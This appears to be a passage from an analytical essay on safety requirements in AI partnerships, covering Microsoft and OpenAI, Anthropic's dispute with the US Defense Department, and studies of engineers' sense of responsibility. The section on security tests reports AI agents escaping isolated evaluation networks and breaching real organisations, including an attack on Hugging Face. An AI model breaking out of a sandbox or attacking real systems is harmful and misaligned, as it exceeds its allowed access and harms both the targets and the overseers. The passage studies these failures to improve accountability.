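In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties further. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, OpenAI could offer its products through any cloud provider, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft until 2030 would no longer depend on technological progress. Both partners could now leave more easily than in 2022. The models give no single prediction for how this affects a joint safety review, because an easier exit helps a strict partner as much as a lax one.

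It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists, since the October 2025 announcement didn't mention it. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code for its own AI would forbid models to resist correction or shutdown, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'* (2026). If the partners now rely on separate rules, the joint review may have ended as they gradually separated, without either proposing to lower the review's thresholds.

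### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Public accounts of Microsoft's test in India include no mention of a threat to leave, but in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, the threat was public and had a deadline. Anthropic and the department were supplier and customer, not joint developers, but they worked under the same written terms. In July 2025, Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million, and its usage policy limited what the military could do with its Claude models.

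In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic accepted nearly all military uses but insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

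Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. Its annualised revenue was about $14 billion at the time, so the full $200 million, even if spent in a single year, would have been about 1.4% of the total. The department had more to lose in the short run, because it already used Claude on its classified networks and would need months to replace it.

The department therefore went beyond threatening to take its business elsewhere. It warned that it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, or declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That label could drive away other customers that work for the military. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger to it.

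When Anthropic held out, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, with a phase-out of up to six months, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Anthropic sued in March, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. In Slapin's game, the more a reluctant partner would lose by leaving, the more likely it should be to accept the other side's rule. Anthropic still refused, perhaps because it valued its reputation with employees and customers more than the lost revenue, or because it expected the courts to remove the penalty.

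At the end of March, a federal judge in California suspended the ban on Anthropic and a designation against it, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of defence contracts but could work with other agencies while the lawsuits continued.

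OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. The contract allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The published limit on weapons applied where law, regulation or department policy required human control, so it could change if the department changed its policy. A few days later, after criticism, the parties added a more explicit ban on the intentional surveillance of Americans.

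OpenAI also planned to enforce its limits by running the models in the cloud, keeping control of its safety filters and involving its own cleared staff. A supplier that can switch on a filter has some protection beyond a contract clause. But a limit that follows the customer's own policy is weaker because the customer can change it.

Anthropic kept both of its exceptions, and its relationship with the department broke down. Anthropic's limits were fixed, while those of the supplier that replaced it depended more on existing law and policy. Limits on the military's use of AI may therefore have loosened even though Anthropic's own requirements did not. A study of Anthropic's contract alone would record the break-up but miss this possible loosening.

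In the same week, Anthropic relaxed its general promise to pause development, although no partner was threatening to leave. It kept the two limits over which it faced an ultimatum. This contrast is some evidence against the idea that requirements weaken mainly when a partner threatens to leave. But Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing, whereas the two limits affected a small part of its business. The dispute was also highly public, and a company may give way more readily in unreported private talks.

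### Tests that reached real systems

The Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed openly about a limit. In several security tests in 2026, everyone agreed on the requirement, but it still was not met. These tests measure how well an AI model can break into computer systems, so the testers have to keep the model inside an isolated network of practice targets.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped during such a test and attacked Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency.

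The developers supplied the models, but isolating them can involve several parties. An outside firm may write the test, a cloud provider may run the network, and the developer may set the model's permissions. Suppose the testing firm wrongly believes the developer has blocked internet access, while the developer wrongly believes the firm's practice network has no outside connection. The model can then reach the internet even though each company did what it thought was its job.

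Calling a test "misconfigured" identifies the mistake but not the person who should have caught it. Koch's principle for military AI, that a particular person must always be responsible, would help. For instance, a contract could require one named party to try to reach the internet from inside the test before every run, and let that party cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. Without such a clause, investigators have to work out afterwards who was responsible, and they lack the complete record that the computer judge had in Wilson and Wu's experiment.

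Unequal exit could make such failures more likely. A testing firm needs access to the developers' models, while a large developer can usually hire another firm or run the test itself. A firm that insists on an extra week of isolation checks may therefore lose the work. But people also misconfigure networks without such pressure, so the breaches aren't evidence of it. The breaches also led both companies to tighten their practice, at least for a time, by suspending some of their riskier testing or training.

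### How engineers describe their share of responsibility

Engineers may regard a safety question as someone else's job long before an incident occurs. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects about responsible AI guidelines, which typically tell developers to consider how their systems might cause harm.

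The engineers interviewed often thought that these questions were outside their power, ability or responsibility. Modern AI systems combine components from different sources, and the engineers tended to leave the questions to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain. For example, an engineer who builds a general image-recognition tool may reason that only the customer knows whether it will sort fruit or identify protesters, while the customer may reason that only the engineer knows how it was trained.

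Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large projects possible because nobody has to understand everything, but it also encourages engineers to see themselves as responsible only for their own component. The drafters of the EU's code reasoned similarly when they moved discrimination off the main list of risks.

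Widder and Nafus criticise checklists that assume one engineer can see and control the whole system, and suggest working out engineers' responsibilities from their actual positions and relationships. In the medical project, the laboratory may be unable to inspect the agency's data, but it can ask how the agency vetted them and refuse to train on them until it gets an answer.

In a later study of trust, *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (2025), Agathe Balayn and colleagues interviewed 71 practitioners who worked with large language models. They found that people could rely too much on others in the chain when they knew little about them or had less power. This bears more directly on unequal exit, because a small company that can't inspect a supplier's model or easily switch suppliers may have little choice but to trust it.

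Both studies describe how people saw their work at one time, and neither followed a particular requirement from signing to revision. Engineers who say that a question isn't their job may also still answer it when a colleague insists. To link these attitudes to weaker safety requirements, researchers would need to interview people on both sides of one partnership more than once and compare their answers with the limits in force at the time. The staff who prepared reviews for the Deployment Safety Board before and after the 2025 contract would be an obvious group to interview.
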